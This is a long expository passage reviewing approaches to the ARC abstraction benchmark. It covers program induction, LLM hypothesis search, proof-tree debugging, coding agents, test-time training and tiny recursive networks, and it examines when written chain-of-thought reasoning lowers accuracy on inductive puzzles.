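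This is the main argument for *program induction*, an approach that Tenenbaum, Brenden Lake and Kevin Ellis did much to develop. Its hypotheses are programs, rather than sets such as the powers of two, which Tenenbaum used in his number game. A small stock of operations can therefore express an unlimited number of rules. In 2015 Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built a system that learned a new handwritten character from one example by inferring a program for the pen strokes. According to *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the main difficulty with such systems is that the more rules they can express, the more computing they need to find the right one.

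### One puzzle, step by step

Suppose the demonstrations map [3,1,2] to [2,1,3] and [4,4,7] to [7,4,4]. The solver proposes some rules, runs each one on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.

| Proposed rule | Result for [3,1,2] | Result for [4,4,7] | Demonstrations passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | [2,1,3] | [7,4,4] | both |
| Swap the first and last numbers | [2,1,3] | [7,4,4] | both |
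| Sort in descending order | [3,2,1] | [7,4,4] | one |
| Move the last number to the front | [2,3,1] | [7,4,4] | one |

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues score a rule $h$ by the share of the $k$ demonstrations that it reproduces:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here the first two rules score 1 and the others score 1/2. The second demonstration is a poor test, since all four rules pass it.

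If no rule had scored 1, the solver would *revise* the best one. If that were "sort in descending order", the solver would find that [3,1,2] should have become [2,1,3], not [3,2,1]. An ad hoc revision would be "sort in descending order, unless the first number is the largest, in which case reverse the list". That rule passes both demonstrations, but it is almost certainly not the one the puzzle's author intended.

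The solver then has to *select* a rule and *apply* it. Reversing a list of three numbers always gives the same result as swapping its ends, because the middle number stays where it is. More demonstrations of that length can't show which rule is correct, but a longer list can. Reversing turns [1,2,3,4] into [4,3,2,1], while swapping the ends turns it into [4,2,3,1]. If [1,2,3,4] is the test input and not a demonstration, the solver has to guess, or submit both answers if it has two attempts.

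A correct rule must fit every demonstration (unless a demonstration contains a mistake), but a rule that fits them all may still be wrong. Testing programs on the demonstrations can therefore only eliminate rules, and choosing among the remaining ones requires a prior. In practice, the prior is often just which programs the system tries first or proposes most often.

The puzzle's author can make it easier to choose between rules by including examples that rule out close rivals. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) generated grid puzzles with five demonstrations and one test pair. They compared each puzzle's rule with every rule that differed from it in one element, plus up to eight that behaved similarly on a fixed set of grids. They kept a puzzle only if every one of these rivals was wrong on at least two of the six pairs. A list puzzle with only three-number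 lists would fail this check. A puzzle that passes may still fit rules that were not among the rivals.

### Searching a fixed vocabulary

The oldest way to propose rules is to try combinations of hand-written operations, together called a *domain-specific language*. The winner of the 2020 ARC competition did this with 142 grid operations. If any operation could follow any other, there would be about 20,000 two-step programs and 407 million four-step programs. A real search can skip many of these, but long rules still soon become impractical to find. This may partly explain why the program did so badly on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules have more parts.

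Ellis and colleagues' system DreamCoder shortens programs by adding useful combinations of operations to its vocabulary. Suppose cropping a grid to its largest object takes three steps. Once that combination becomes a single operation, a five-step rule that contains it becomes a three-step rule. With 142 operations, the number of programs of the necessary length drops from about 58 billion to about 3 million. However, DreamCoder needs related puzzles to learn from, and Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hypothesis Search* that the limited language ties such methods to one kind of problem.

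### Letting a language model propose

Wang and colleagues replaced the special language with Python and the blind search with GPT-4's guesses. Their procedure for grid puzzles has five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the demonstrations as arrays of numbers and writes 64 hypotheses about the rule in English.
2. It condenses them into eight, because testing all 64 would be expensive.
3. It writes eight Python programs for each of the eight hypotheses.
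4. A computer runs the programs on the demonstrations. If none passes them all, GPT-4 sees the error messages and wrong outputs and revises the programs, up to three times.
5. A program that passes every demonstration, or failing that the one that passes the most, produces the answer for the test input.

They tried several versions on 100 of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, allowing one answer per test input.

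| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives the output grid directly | 17% |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without stating hypotheses | 23% |
| The full procedure | 30% |
| A person picks a correct hypothesis from GPT-4's 64 | 33% |
| People write the hypothesis | 45% |

The 2020 winner's program solved 43% of the same puzzles without a language model. The winner could study these public puzzles while choosing the program's operations, but GPT-4's proposals in 2023 were not yet better than a well-chosen set of operations.

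GPT-4 often failed to find the rule, and often failed to turn a correct rule into a working program. With 64 hypotheses per puzzle, it found a correct rule for 49 of the 100 puzzles, and it wrote correct programs for 33 of those 49.

The best evidence for executing rules as programs comes from a side experiment in which Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 hypotheses written by people and asked it to produce the output grid itself. It solved 19% of the puzzles, only two percentage points more than with no hypothesis. When it turned the same hypotheses into Python programs instead, it solved 45%. So for many puzzles, GPT-4 could express a rule as code even though it could not carry out the rule itself.

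Wang and colleagues found only one of these puzzles where a program passed every demonstration but failed the test input. Such failures are rarer here than the list puzzle suggests because a grid program has to get every cell right in several grids, which is hard to do by accident. But the risk grows with the number of programs. If one wrong program in a thousand fits by luck, a batch of 64 wrong programs has about a 6% chance of containing at least one that fits, while a batch of 8,000 will contain about eight.

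### Models that misapply their own rules

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues ran a similar loop with GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, with up to three rounds of five hypotheses each. After each round, they showed GPT-4 the demonstrations that its best rule got wrong. The table shows the share of puzzles where GPT-4 got every test input right.

| Puzzle | Direct answers | Rules proposed, tested and revised |
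|---|---|---|
| Finding which objects set off a machine | 28.0% | 59.0% |
| Translating phrases of invented words | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Transforming lists of numbers | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Transforming five-by-five grids | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Lake and colleagues designed the translation task, which gives the solver 14 example phrases from which to work out a small grammar. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 61.7% of the individual translations right but never a complete set. A majority vote among five direct answers didn't help on this task or on lists, so extra guesses alone don't explain the gains.

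Qiu, Jiang and colleagues then removed the software that executed the rules and asked GPT-4 to apply the rules it had written. On the translation task, where those rules were grammars, the share of complete sets fell from over 80% to almost zero, and asking GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't close the gap. Reasoning models have probably narrowed this gap since then, judging by their results on I-RAVEN-X.

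GPT-4 also tended to keep its first rule and add exceptions, as it did with "sort in descending order". In another case, it started with "remove the value 2 from the list" and changed this to removing 6 if the list contained a 6, and 2 otherwise. If the first rule was completely wrong, adding exceptions seldom led to the right one.

Proposing more rules per round didn't always help. On the translation task, GPT-4 got 95% of the sets completely right with one rule per round but 85% with five. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues suspect that when there are more rules to choose from, the one that best fits the demonstrations sometimes generalizes worse.

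The loop also depends heavily on correct demonstrations. Changing one or two numbers in one of eight list demonstrations substantially lowered GPT-4's accuracy, and lowered people's accuracy by less. A solver that requires a rule to fit every demonstration will reject the right rule if one demonstration contains an error, as happens in a few of the original ARC puzzles.

### More programs and better guesses

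In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each grid puzzle, kept those that reproduced the demonstrations, and reported a score of about 50% on public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The false-fit problem is most acute in this method, since several of the remaining programs may produce different outputs for the test input. Nguyen and Trinh write that precision on the test input matters as much as how often the system finds a program that fits.

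A fixed model doesn't learn from the wrong programs it generates. SOAR, a system by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, trains the language model on programs from its own searches. A wrong program can still be a useful training example, because it correctly solves some other puzzle. For example, a program that turns [3,1,2] into [3,2,1] fails the list puzzle above, but it solves one where the rule is to sort in descending order. SOAR treats the program's outputs as the right answers to a new puzzle and adds that puzzle to its training data, so the model makes better proposals in the next search. According to ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the competition, SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made language or a collection of human solutions.

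Two other entrants in 2025 used evolutionary search, in which the better candidates serve as the starting point for the next ones. Eric Pang's system evolved Python programs and, like DreamCoder, built up a library of useful parts. Jeremy Berman's system evolved rules in plain English, which can be easier to write than code, but a language model then has to apply them. ARC Prize calls all such methods *refinement loops*. One built by the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%.

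### Finding the step that went wrong

These loops usually show the model that an output was wrong but not which part of the rule caused the error. Qiu, Zou and colleagues, whose method solved 98.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, give the model a record of how the program reached its output. They write the rules in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of statements such as "A is true if B and C are true". The computer runs a program by trying to prove a conclusion from these statements, and the steps of the proof form a tree.

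In the puzzle about groups of grey cells, small groups turn green. A first attempt at the rule might be:

```
group G turns green  if  G is a group of grey cells
                     and G is not the largest group
```

This rule works on the first demonstration, but in the second it wrongly turns the group of three green. Ordinary feedback would show only that three cells have the wrong colour. In the proof tree, the conclusion "this group turns green" rests on two premises, that it is a group of grey cells and that it is not the largest. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the fault must be in the rule that connects them. The model can keep the code that finds and measures groups and has to change only the second condition, to "G has fewer than three cells".

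Ehud Shapiro introduced this method in 1982 under the name *algorithmic program debugging*. A statement "$H$ if $B_1, \ldots, B_k$" is faulty when every $B_i$ is true under the intended rule but $H$ is not. Shapiro's procedure relies on an authority that knows what should be true. Qiu, Zou and colleagues instead use a language model, which evaluates each step from the demonstrations and may be wrong.

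Eight searches run for each puzzle. Each search writes one program and repairs it up to nine times, and a vote picks the two final answers.

| Model | First programs | Repairs with ordinary feedback | Repairs with proof trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 49.2% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | not tested | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | not tested | 5.0% |

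In Qiu, Zou and colleagues' results, more than half of the improvement for both Gemini models came from ordinary feedback, although they attribute the gains mainly to the proof trees. There is no comparison with ordinary feedback for GPT-5.5, so nobody can tell how much the proof trees contributed to its 98.3%.

Proof trees appeared to help more on the matrix puzzles, but much of that gain made up for the models' difficulty with Prolog. On a version of I-RAVEN-X, Prolog programs solved 39.6% of the puzzles with ordinary feedback and 88.6% with proof trees. Python programs with ordinary feedback solved 81.6%, seven points less than Prolog with proof trees.

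The repairs also need a reasonable starting point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved its own programs by barely a point, but when it repaired programs by Gemini 3 Pro, the score rose from 27.9% to 42.9%. With the same debugging method, it could evidently fix nearly right rules but not hopeless ones, which fits what Qiu, Jiang and colleagues had seen in GPT-4.

### Search without a neural network

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system that proposes rules without a neural network. It uses evolutionary search to find the program that best compresses the demonstrations. Hand-written pattern matchers based on core knowledge guide the search.

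The idea behind compression is that a good rule is a short way to write down the data. One standard way to measure this is to add the length of the program to the length of a list of corrections for whatever it gets wrong:

$$\text{total length} = \text{length of program} + \text{length of corrections}.$$

"Reverse the list" is short and needs no corrections for the list puzzle. A program that stores the two outputs also needs no corrections, but it gets longer with every demonstration. Counting corrections also gives credit for partial success. A grid program that gets all but three cells right has a short list of corrections, so an evolutionary search can keep and improve it. A plain count of passed demonstrations would score it as a complete failure.

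AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. The 2020 winner's program scored 1.6% on the semi-private puzzles. Case and Danger consider their result on par with the top three entries of 2025, but those entries were tested on hidden puzzles.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. This is weak evidence that the two approaches complement each other, because the combination may have gained little or nothing over NVARC alone. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's released model several times and got an average of 28.96%, and they found that repeated runs of the same NVARC setup varied with a standard deviation of about two points. Case and Danger offer AlexNot as proof that search over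 readable programs can solve some of these puzzles for almost no money, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

### Coding agents

Hypothesis Search fixed the steps in advance. A *coding agent*, by contrast, is a language model that can write files, run code and decide what to do next based on the result. On a grid puzzle, it might first write a few lines of code to count the objects, then test a guess about them, and drop the guess if one demonstration contradicts it.

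Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, keeps its program-writing agents in separate workspaces until the revision stage so that one agent's wrong idea doesn't spread to the others. The competition allows no internet access and provides four modest graphics processors for twelve hours, so Frieder had to shrink the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by removing some parts and storing many of the remaining weights in three bits each. One of the submissions also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The paper credits the result to many such choices together rather than to any single component.

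Nguyen and Trinh used the same open model as Frieder under the same limits. They gave it a tool for checking programs and scored 56.67% on the semi-private puzzles. The gap of about 30 points between the two results must come largely from how they each adapted and used the model, though the papers don't show which differences mattered most.

Nguyen and Trinh had the smaller Qwen3.8-27B answer first and then write a program. If the program solved the demonstrations, its output could serve as the second attempt, and these answers were usually right. This and other changes, mostly to how the model ran rather than how it was trained, raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%.

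Agents can run their own tests in ARC-AGI-3, where each puzzle is a game with unstated rules. An agent can choose an action that would have different results under two rival rules and see which result it gets, whereas the solver of the list puzzle couldn't ask what happens to [1,2,3,4]. Frieder's agents do this in short batches of actions. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful code, which remain available after the model's memory of the conversation fills up.

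Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have the agent write the whole game as a program. The program has to predict what the agent has already observed, and the agent then uses it to plan ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method, compared with 13.33% on its own. The scores measure how few actions it needed compared with people playing for the first time. The higher score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

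Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2. Chen and the other prizewinners released open-source solutions that run offline. Faisal attributes that year's progress in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but this description is too broad to place Chen's system among these methods.

### Cost, vocabulary and rules that resist code

For a while, the obvious objection to proposing and testing rules was the cost. Wang and colleagues spent up to $1.50 to test a single hypothesis, so testing all 64 would have cost as much as $96 per puzzle. Poetiq's loop raised the cost of Gemini 3 Pro from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. In early 2026, Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* reported that another search-based solver scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles at $38.99 each.

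Cost is now a much weaker objection. The competition's limits allow about twelve minutes on one graphics processor for each of the 240 hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize put the cost of the 2025 winner, which ran under the same limits, at $0.20 per puzzle. Frieder's system therefore did better than Land's at a small fraction of the running cost, excluding training.

The number of rules the procedure tries is still a problem for it as an account of human thinking. People often solve these puzzles within a few minutes, so they can't be testing thousands of programs. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people consider only a few hypotheses at a time. People could still be proposing and testing rules, but only if their first guesses are very good, and then their success would depend mostly on how they produce those guesses.

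A related objection is that someone who writes a vocabulary of 142 grid operations after studying the public puzzles has already worked out much of what the rules will be about. The same objection applies to AlexNot's pattern matchers and to the grid-reading operations that Qiu, Zou and colleagues supply in Prolog. Systems that use Python largely avoid the problem, because Python has no operations designed for these puzzles. Their preferences among rules come instead from the language model's training, where they are harder to inspect. A supporter of program induction can reply that people also bring core knowledge to the puzzles.

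Some rules are easy to grasp but hard to program. Wang and colleagues describe a puzzle, 444801d8, in which the solver must find an irregular shape and fill it in an irregular way. GPT-4 couldn't program this even with a correct description. In another puzzle, a person's description mentioned a "color pattern on the left side", and GPT-4 took this to mean the first three columns. It succeeded with its own description, which mentioned a 3-by-3 coloured square.

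People also rely on comparisons that a computer can't execute. For one small grid puzzle, participants in a study by Qiu, Jiang and colleagues described the rule as dropping the object and deleting any row it completes, as in the game Tetris. For the same puzzle, GPT-4 listed conditions on individual cells and their neighbours.

Such cases show that a grid puzzle's rule can be hard to program, but not that it is impossible. Hodel wrote a program for each of the 400 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and the Prolog system, using GPT-5.5, solved all but two of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles. Rules are harder to program outside grid puzzles, where they may depend on recognising a face or a sarcastic remark, and nobody knows how to write down the conditions for doing so. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the program call a trained network for such steps. The rule would still be explicit,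 but the program could make errors when applying it.

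## Whether a solver needs to state the rule before answering

When a rule is hard to write as a program, a solver can produce the answer grid directly. Supporters of program induction see this as a loss because the solver then has no stated rule to check. Others think a network can learn to carry out a rule without stating it, much as people follow rules of grammar that they can't put into words. The two sides disagree partly about scores and partly about whether a network has found a rule if its weights carry it out.

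### The same network trained both ways

Program-writing and direct-answering systems are hard to compare because they usually also differ in their models and training data. Li and colleagues removed most of these differences by training two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program from the demonstrations, and the other to write the output grid.

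The team wrote 100 programs by hand, later 160, for ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles. Each program came with an English description and a function for making new input grids. Language models then altered and recombined these programs to produce hundreds of thousands of new training puzzles.

Li and colleagues also combined the two copies into a system that used a program if it found one that reproduced the demonstrations, and otherwise used the direct answer. This order makes sense because it is clear when a program search has failed, but not when a direct answer is wrong. The table shows the share of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles that each version solved within two attempts.

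| Training puzzles | Programs | Direct answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, by GPT-4o mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| Largest set, with test-time training for direct answers | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |

In the first row, direct answers added 8.4 points to the programs' score, so the program copy had found no working program for roughly three-fifths of the puzzles that the direct copy solved. This difference persisted when the team trained many copies from different random starting points. The program-writing copies solved much the same puzzles as one another, and so did the direct-answering copies.

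On ConceptARC, programs did best at counting, while direct answers did best at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or vertical, or nearer the top or bottom. Programs also had an advantage on rules that combined several concepts. Both approaches beat people on the fifth of the puzzles that people found hardest, and did worse than people on the easiest fifth. Some rules that are hard to see can evidently be written as short Python programs.

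In theory, with unlimited training data, each of the two copies could learn to give the same answers as the other. The large difference between them therefore probably reflects what a network of this size learns easily, rather than a limit on what direct answering can do.

Reaching 38% with programs also took a large search, of up to 20,000 programs per puzzle. Under the competition's limits, which allowed only a few hundred programs per puzzle, they solved 4% of the private puzzles, compared with 18% for direct answers. About 9% of the programs that reproduced every demonstration still gave the wrong output for the test input, though a majority vote among the programs that fit the demonstrations would have given the right answer in about half of these cases.

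### Training on the puzzle itself

The direct copy gained a great deal from *test-time training*, in which a model adjusts its weights on a puzzle's demonstrations before answering. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, developed a more effective version. For a puzzle with three demonstrations, A, B and C, it works like this:

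1. Leave out one demonstration at a time. This gives three small puzzles with known answers: A and B with C as the test, A and C with B as the test, and B and C with A as the test.
2. Make more versions by rotating and mirroring the grids, swapping colours and reordering the demonstrations. Eight rotations and reflections and two orders turn three small puzzles into 48, before any colour changes.
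3. Train a small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*, on up to 250 of these puzzles. The rest of the network stays as it was.
4. Solve the real puzzle in several transformed versions, and undo the transformation on each answer.
5. Take the three most common answers from each transformation, then submit the two most common overall. The next puzzle gets a new adapter.

Each transformation applies to every grid in a small puzzle, so the demonstrations remain consistent with one another. For instance, a clockwise quarter-turn changes "move down" to "move left" in every demonstration.

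The earlier puzzle about small groups turning green shows how this training can favour one rule over another. From demonstration 1 alone, the model may predict that every group except the largest turns green. With demonstration 2 as the test, it would wrongly colour the group of three green, and the training would make that answer less likely. A program search would use demonstration 2 to reject the wrong rule, while test-time training uses it to move the weights away from that rule without writing the rule down.

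On a sample of 80 puzzles, the method raised the accuracy of a model with a billion parameters about sixfold. Akyürek and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method. The model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the transformations, 38% fewer when it trained on single pairs of grids instead of small puzzles, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter.

Test-time training and voting raised a larger model's score on the full set of 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same method scored 53.0% with the copy of Li and colleagues' model that answers directly. Adding their programs raised this to 61.9%, slightly above the average online worker's 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles.

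The direct copy originally solved 42.2% of the puzzles that programs could solve, and it solved 73.5% of them with Akyürek and colleagues' method. Most of these puzzles therefore didn't require an explicit program, although any improvement to the direct copy would have raised that share somewhat. Programs still added almost nine points to the final score.

Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks. With ten examples per task, average accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. Matching brackets was among the tasks that improved most, but accuracy at evaluating expressions made of *and*, *or* and *not* fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The team suspects that the method helps a model pick up structural patterns but does little to improve step-by-step calculation, which is similar to the division Li and colleagues found.

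The winning entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions both relied on test-time training. NVARC, the 2025 winner, scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, and the runner-up scored 16.53%. NVARC improved on the 2024 winner's method, trained on many synthetic puzzles, and combined the resulting model with components based on a much smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model.

Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as a program search in which the network's weights are the program. By this description, NVARC finds a rule for each puzzle, although nobody can read it. The description is generous, because any network that turns inputs into outputs then counts as a program, even one that works only on grids much like the demonstrations.

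### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with 7 million parameters, has no knowledge of language and never states a rule. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that TRM solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2's. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, solved 15.8% and 1.3%.

TRM works on three things: the input grid $x$, its current answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$, all of them lists of numbers. A single two-layer network $f$ first updates the notes six times and then the answer once:

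$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z).$$

The network repeats this cycle three times in each improvement step and takes up to 16 steps. During training, its answer is compared with the correct one after each step. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the network needs both lists because without $z$ it would lose the record of how it reached its answer, and without $y$ it would have to store the answer in $z$. On a set of very hard Sudokus, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9% when the network had only one list.

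TRM doesn't receive the demonstrations as input when it answers. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains how this works in TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The network receives an input grid and an identification number for the puzzle. Before the test, it trained on that puzzle's demonstrations, labeled with the same number, so it had to learn which transformation each number stands for.

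Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, gave a trained TRM the wrong numbers, and its accuracy dropped from 40% to zero. They suggest that the number retrieves a stored program, which the shared network then runs. The drop counts less against TRM than it seems to, because the number is TRM's only clue to the rule, and a person who saw the test input without any demonstrations would also fail. But the result confirms that TRM finds its rules during training and only applies them during the test.

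Repeated refinement steps matter little when the networks answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM reached 38.25% after its first step and 40.50% at the end. Voting over 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle contributed much more, raising the score from 29.25% to 40.00%. In ARC Prize's experiments with HRM, training with repeated refinement raised even the network's single-pass score by more than 15 points. So refinement seems to help mainly during training, and there is little sign that these networks work through a long chain of reasoning when they answer.

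The figure of 7 million parameters also excludes the separate list of 512 numbers that TRM stores for each transformed version of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, these lists could contain about 490 million numbers. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde objects that this makes TRM more like a lookup table than its label suggests. But each list serves only one version of one puzzle, so 7 million is a fair count of the weights that all the puzzles share.

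A network of this kind needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle, which is a problem in a competition with hidden puzzles and a time limit. According to McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), TRM's full training takes about 750,000 steps, but the competition leaves time for about 15,000 smaller ones. McGovern therefore trained TRM on public puzzles beforehand, then fine-tuned it on the hidden ones.

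### Learning from a single puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, a network that learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. It has 76,000 parameters, starts with random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on each puzzle. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles.

Like AlexNot, CompressARC searches for a short description of the puzzle. That description also covers the missing grid, which can contain anything, and the shortest description would most likely fill in the grid by the same rule as the known outputs.

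AlexNot searches for a program, whereas CompressARC trains a network that turns a set of random numbers $z$ into a probability for each colour in each cell. Training minimises

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \sum_{\text{known cells}} -\log_2 P(\text{correct colour}).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify how $z$ for this puzzle differs from random noise. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the network's guesses. A correction takes one bit if the network gives the right colour a probability of one half, and about 0.014 bits if it gives 99%. The cells of the missing grid add no bits, so the network fills them in whatever way follows from its description of the rest.

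The network's design makes it difficult to memorise the known grids in the weights, which the formula doesn't count. By default, the network treats all colours, all demonstrations and all rotations and reflections alike. Anything that distinguishes red from blue, or demonstration 1 from demonstration 2, has to come in through $z$, which the formula does count.

Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to help design these features, along with special operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has very little experience but considerable priors. An ordinary image-processing network trained only on a puzzle's own demonstrations solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. That network lacked both the special design and the compression formula, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

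Such networks may gain more from seeing other puzzles than ARC Prize concluded. HRM's score fell only from 41% to 31% when ARC Prize trained it on the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that learning carries over very little from one puzzle to another, but HRM was still training on 400 different puzzles at once. Training on each puzzle separately is a better test. mvakde's model, a small transformer without TRM's recursion, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles that way, the same as CompressARC, and 44% when it trained on all the puzzles together. More than half of its score therefore depended on other puzzles.

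Training took an hour and a half on one graphics processor and cost 67 cents. Another small transformer, from the collection *arc tiny transformer models*, solved 9% of the same puzzles in a single attempt without test-time training. It solved 47.75% with test-time training and two answers chosen from 128 transformed versions. These results leave little doubt that networks can solve many of the puzzles without language or a stated rule. ARC Prize nevertheless hypothesizes that HRM's approach "will not generalize" because the program stays implicit, but its experiments didn't test this.

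### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

A language model can also state a rule in ordinary prose before it answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curse of CoT* that this lowered accuracy. (CoT stands for *chain of thought*, the usual name for written reasoning.) They tested 16 ordinary language models on nine sets of puzzles, including grids, number lists and invented languages. Direct answers were right about 30% of the time, and answers after written reasoning about 25%. The loss was largest on grids and matrix puzzles, and generally greater for smaller models. On the two sets where they varied the number of demonstrations, adding more widened the gap.

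Part of the explanation may be that the reasoning puts too much text between the demonstrations and the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. Accuracy improved when they moved a model's own reasoning ahead of the demonstrations. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because on two of the puzzle sets the models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer.

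The reasoning itself was also often wrong. Models were worse at finding a rule than at applying a correct one that researchers gave them. On one set of invented-language puzzles, they both found and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet they gave the right answer after written reasoning in 16.7%. So a model can write down a wrong rule and still answer correctly. Zheng and colleagues think the model still responds directly to the demonstrations, as it would without the reasoning. Among the correct answers on number lists, cases where only responding directly worked were 7.5 times as common as cases where only the stated rule worked.

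*Inductive or Deductive?* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which stage is harder. When its method separated finding a rule from applying it, models found the rule almost perfectly on most tasks but were weaker at applying it. GPT-4's trouble applying its own grammars also suggests that application is the harder stage. Which stage is harder probably depends on the puzzle, since a rule can be easy to spot but tedious to apply, or the reverse.

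Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models alongside ordinary ones in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. The models read records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that mixed normal rules with invented ones, and had to state the rules. In one invented rule, a chess piece moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

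The comparison isn't quite fair to the reasoning models, because two of the four had only 32 billion parameters and a third was the "mini" version of Grok 3. Size may therefore account for part of the gap. GPT-4o also judged whether the stated rules were correct, even though it was one of the models tested.

Jin and colleagues found that the most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as the suits of cards. This accounted for between 40% and 61% of the failures, depending on the game and the model. Models also generalised from too few moves or made up rules that nothing in the record supported.

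To explain why more reasoning can make things worse, Jin and colleagues treat each step as a change to the model's belief about the answer. If $e_k$ is the error after step $k$, then

$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ measures the step's relevance, from −1 (misleading) to 1 (perfectly relevant), $\gamma_k$ is how far the model's belief shifts, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. With $\gamma_k = 0.5$, a perfectly relevant step halves the existing error and a completely misleading one increases it by half. Jin and colleagues conclude that there is an ideal number of steps, after which the expected error rises.

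This conclusion also assumes that later steps are worse than earlier ones. If the steps are instead independent and all alike on average, the expected squared error follows $E_k = qE_{k-1} + s$, where $q$ and $s$ are constants and $q$ is positive. Each change is then $q$ times the previous one, so the error can only keep falling or keep rising, rather than fall and then rise. The assumption is plausible for a model that has run out of useful things to check, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

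The harm was at least partly avoidable. Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a fixed outline to follow, worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones on most of the games.

### Whether later models still show the effect

The effect had begun to disappear on grid puzzles even in Zheng and colleagues' own tests, which compared three early reasoning models with four ordinary models that answered directly. On small grids, o1-mini scored 30.2% and DeepSeek R1 28.9%, while the best ordinary model scored 27.5%. On sentences in an artificial notation, though, the best ordinary model scored 36.0% and the best reasoning model 24.0%. Averaged over three sets of puzzles, R1 scored 26.8% and DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 scored 26.5%, but R1 used about thirteen times as many tokens.

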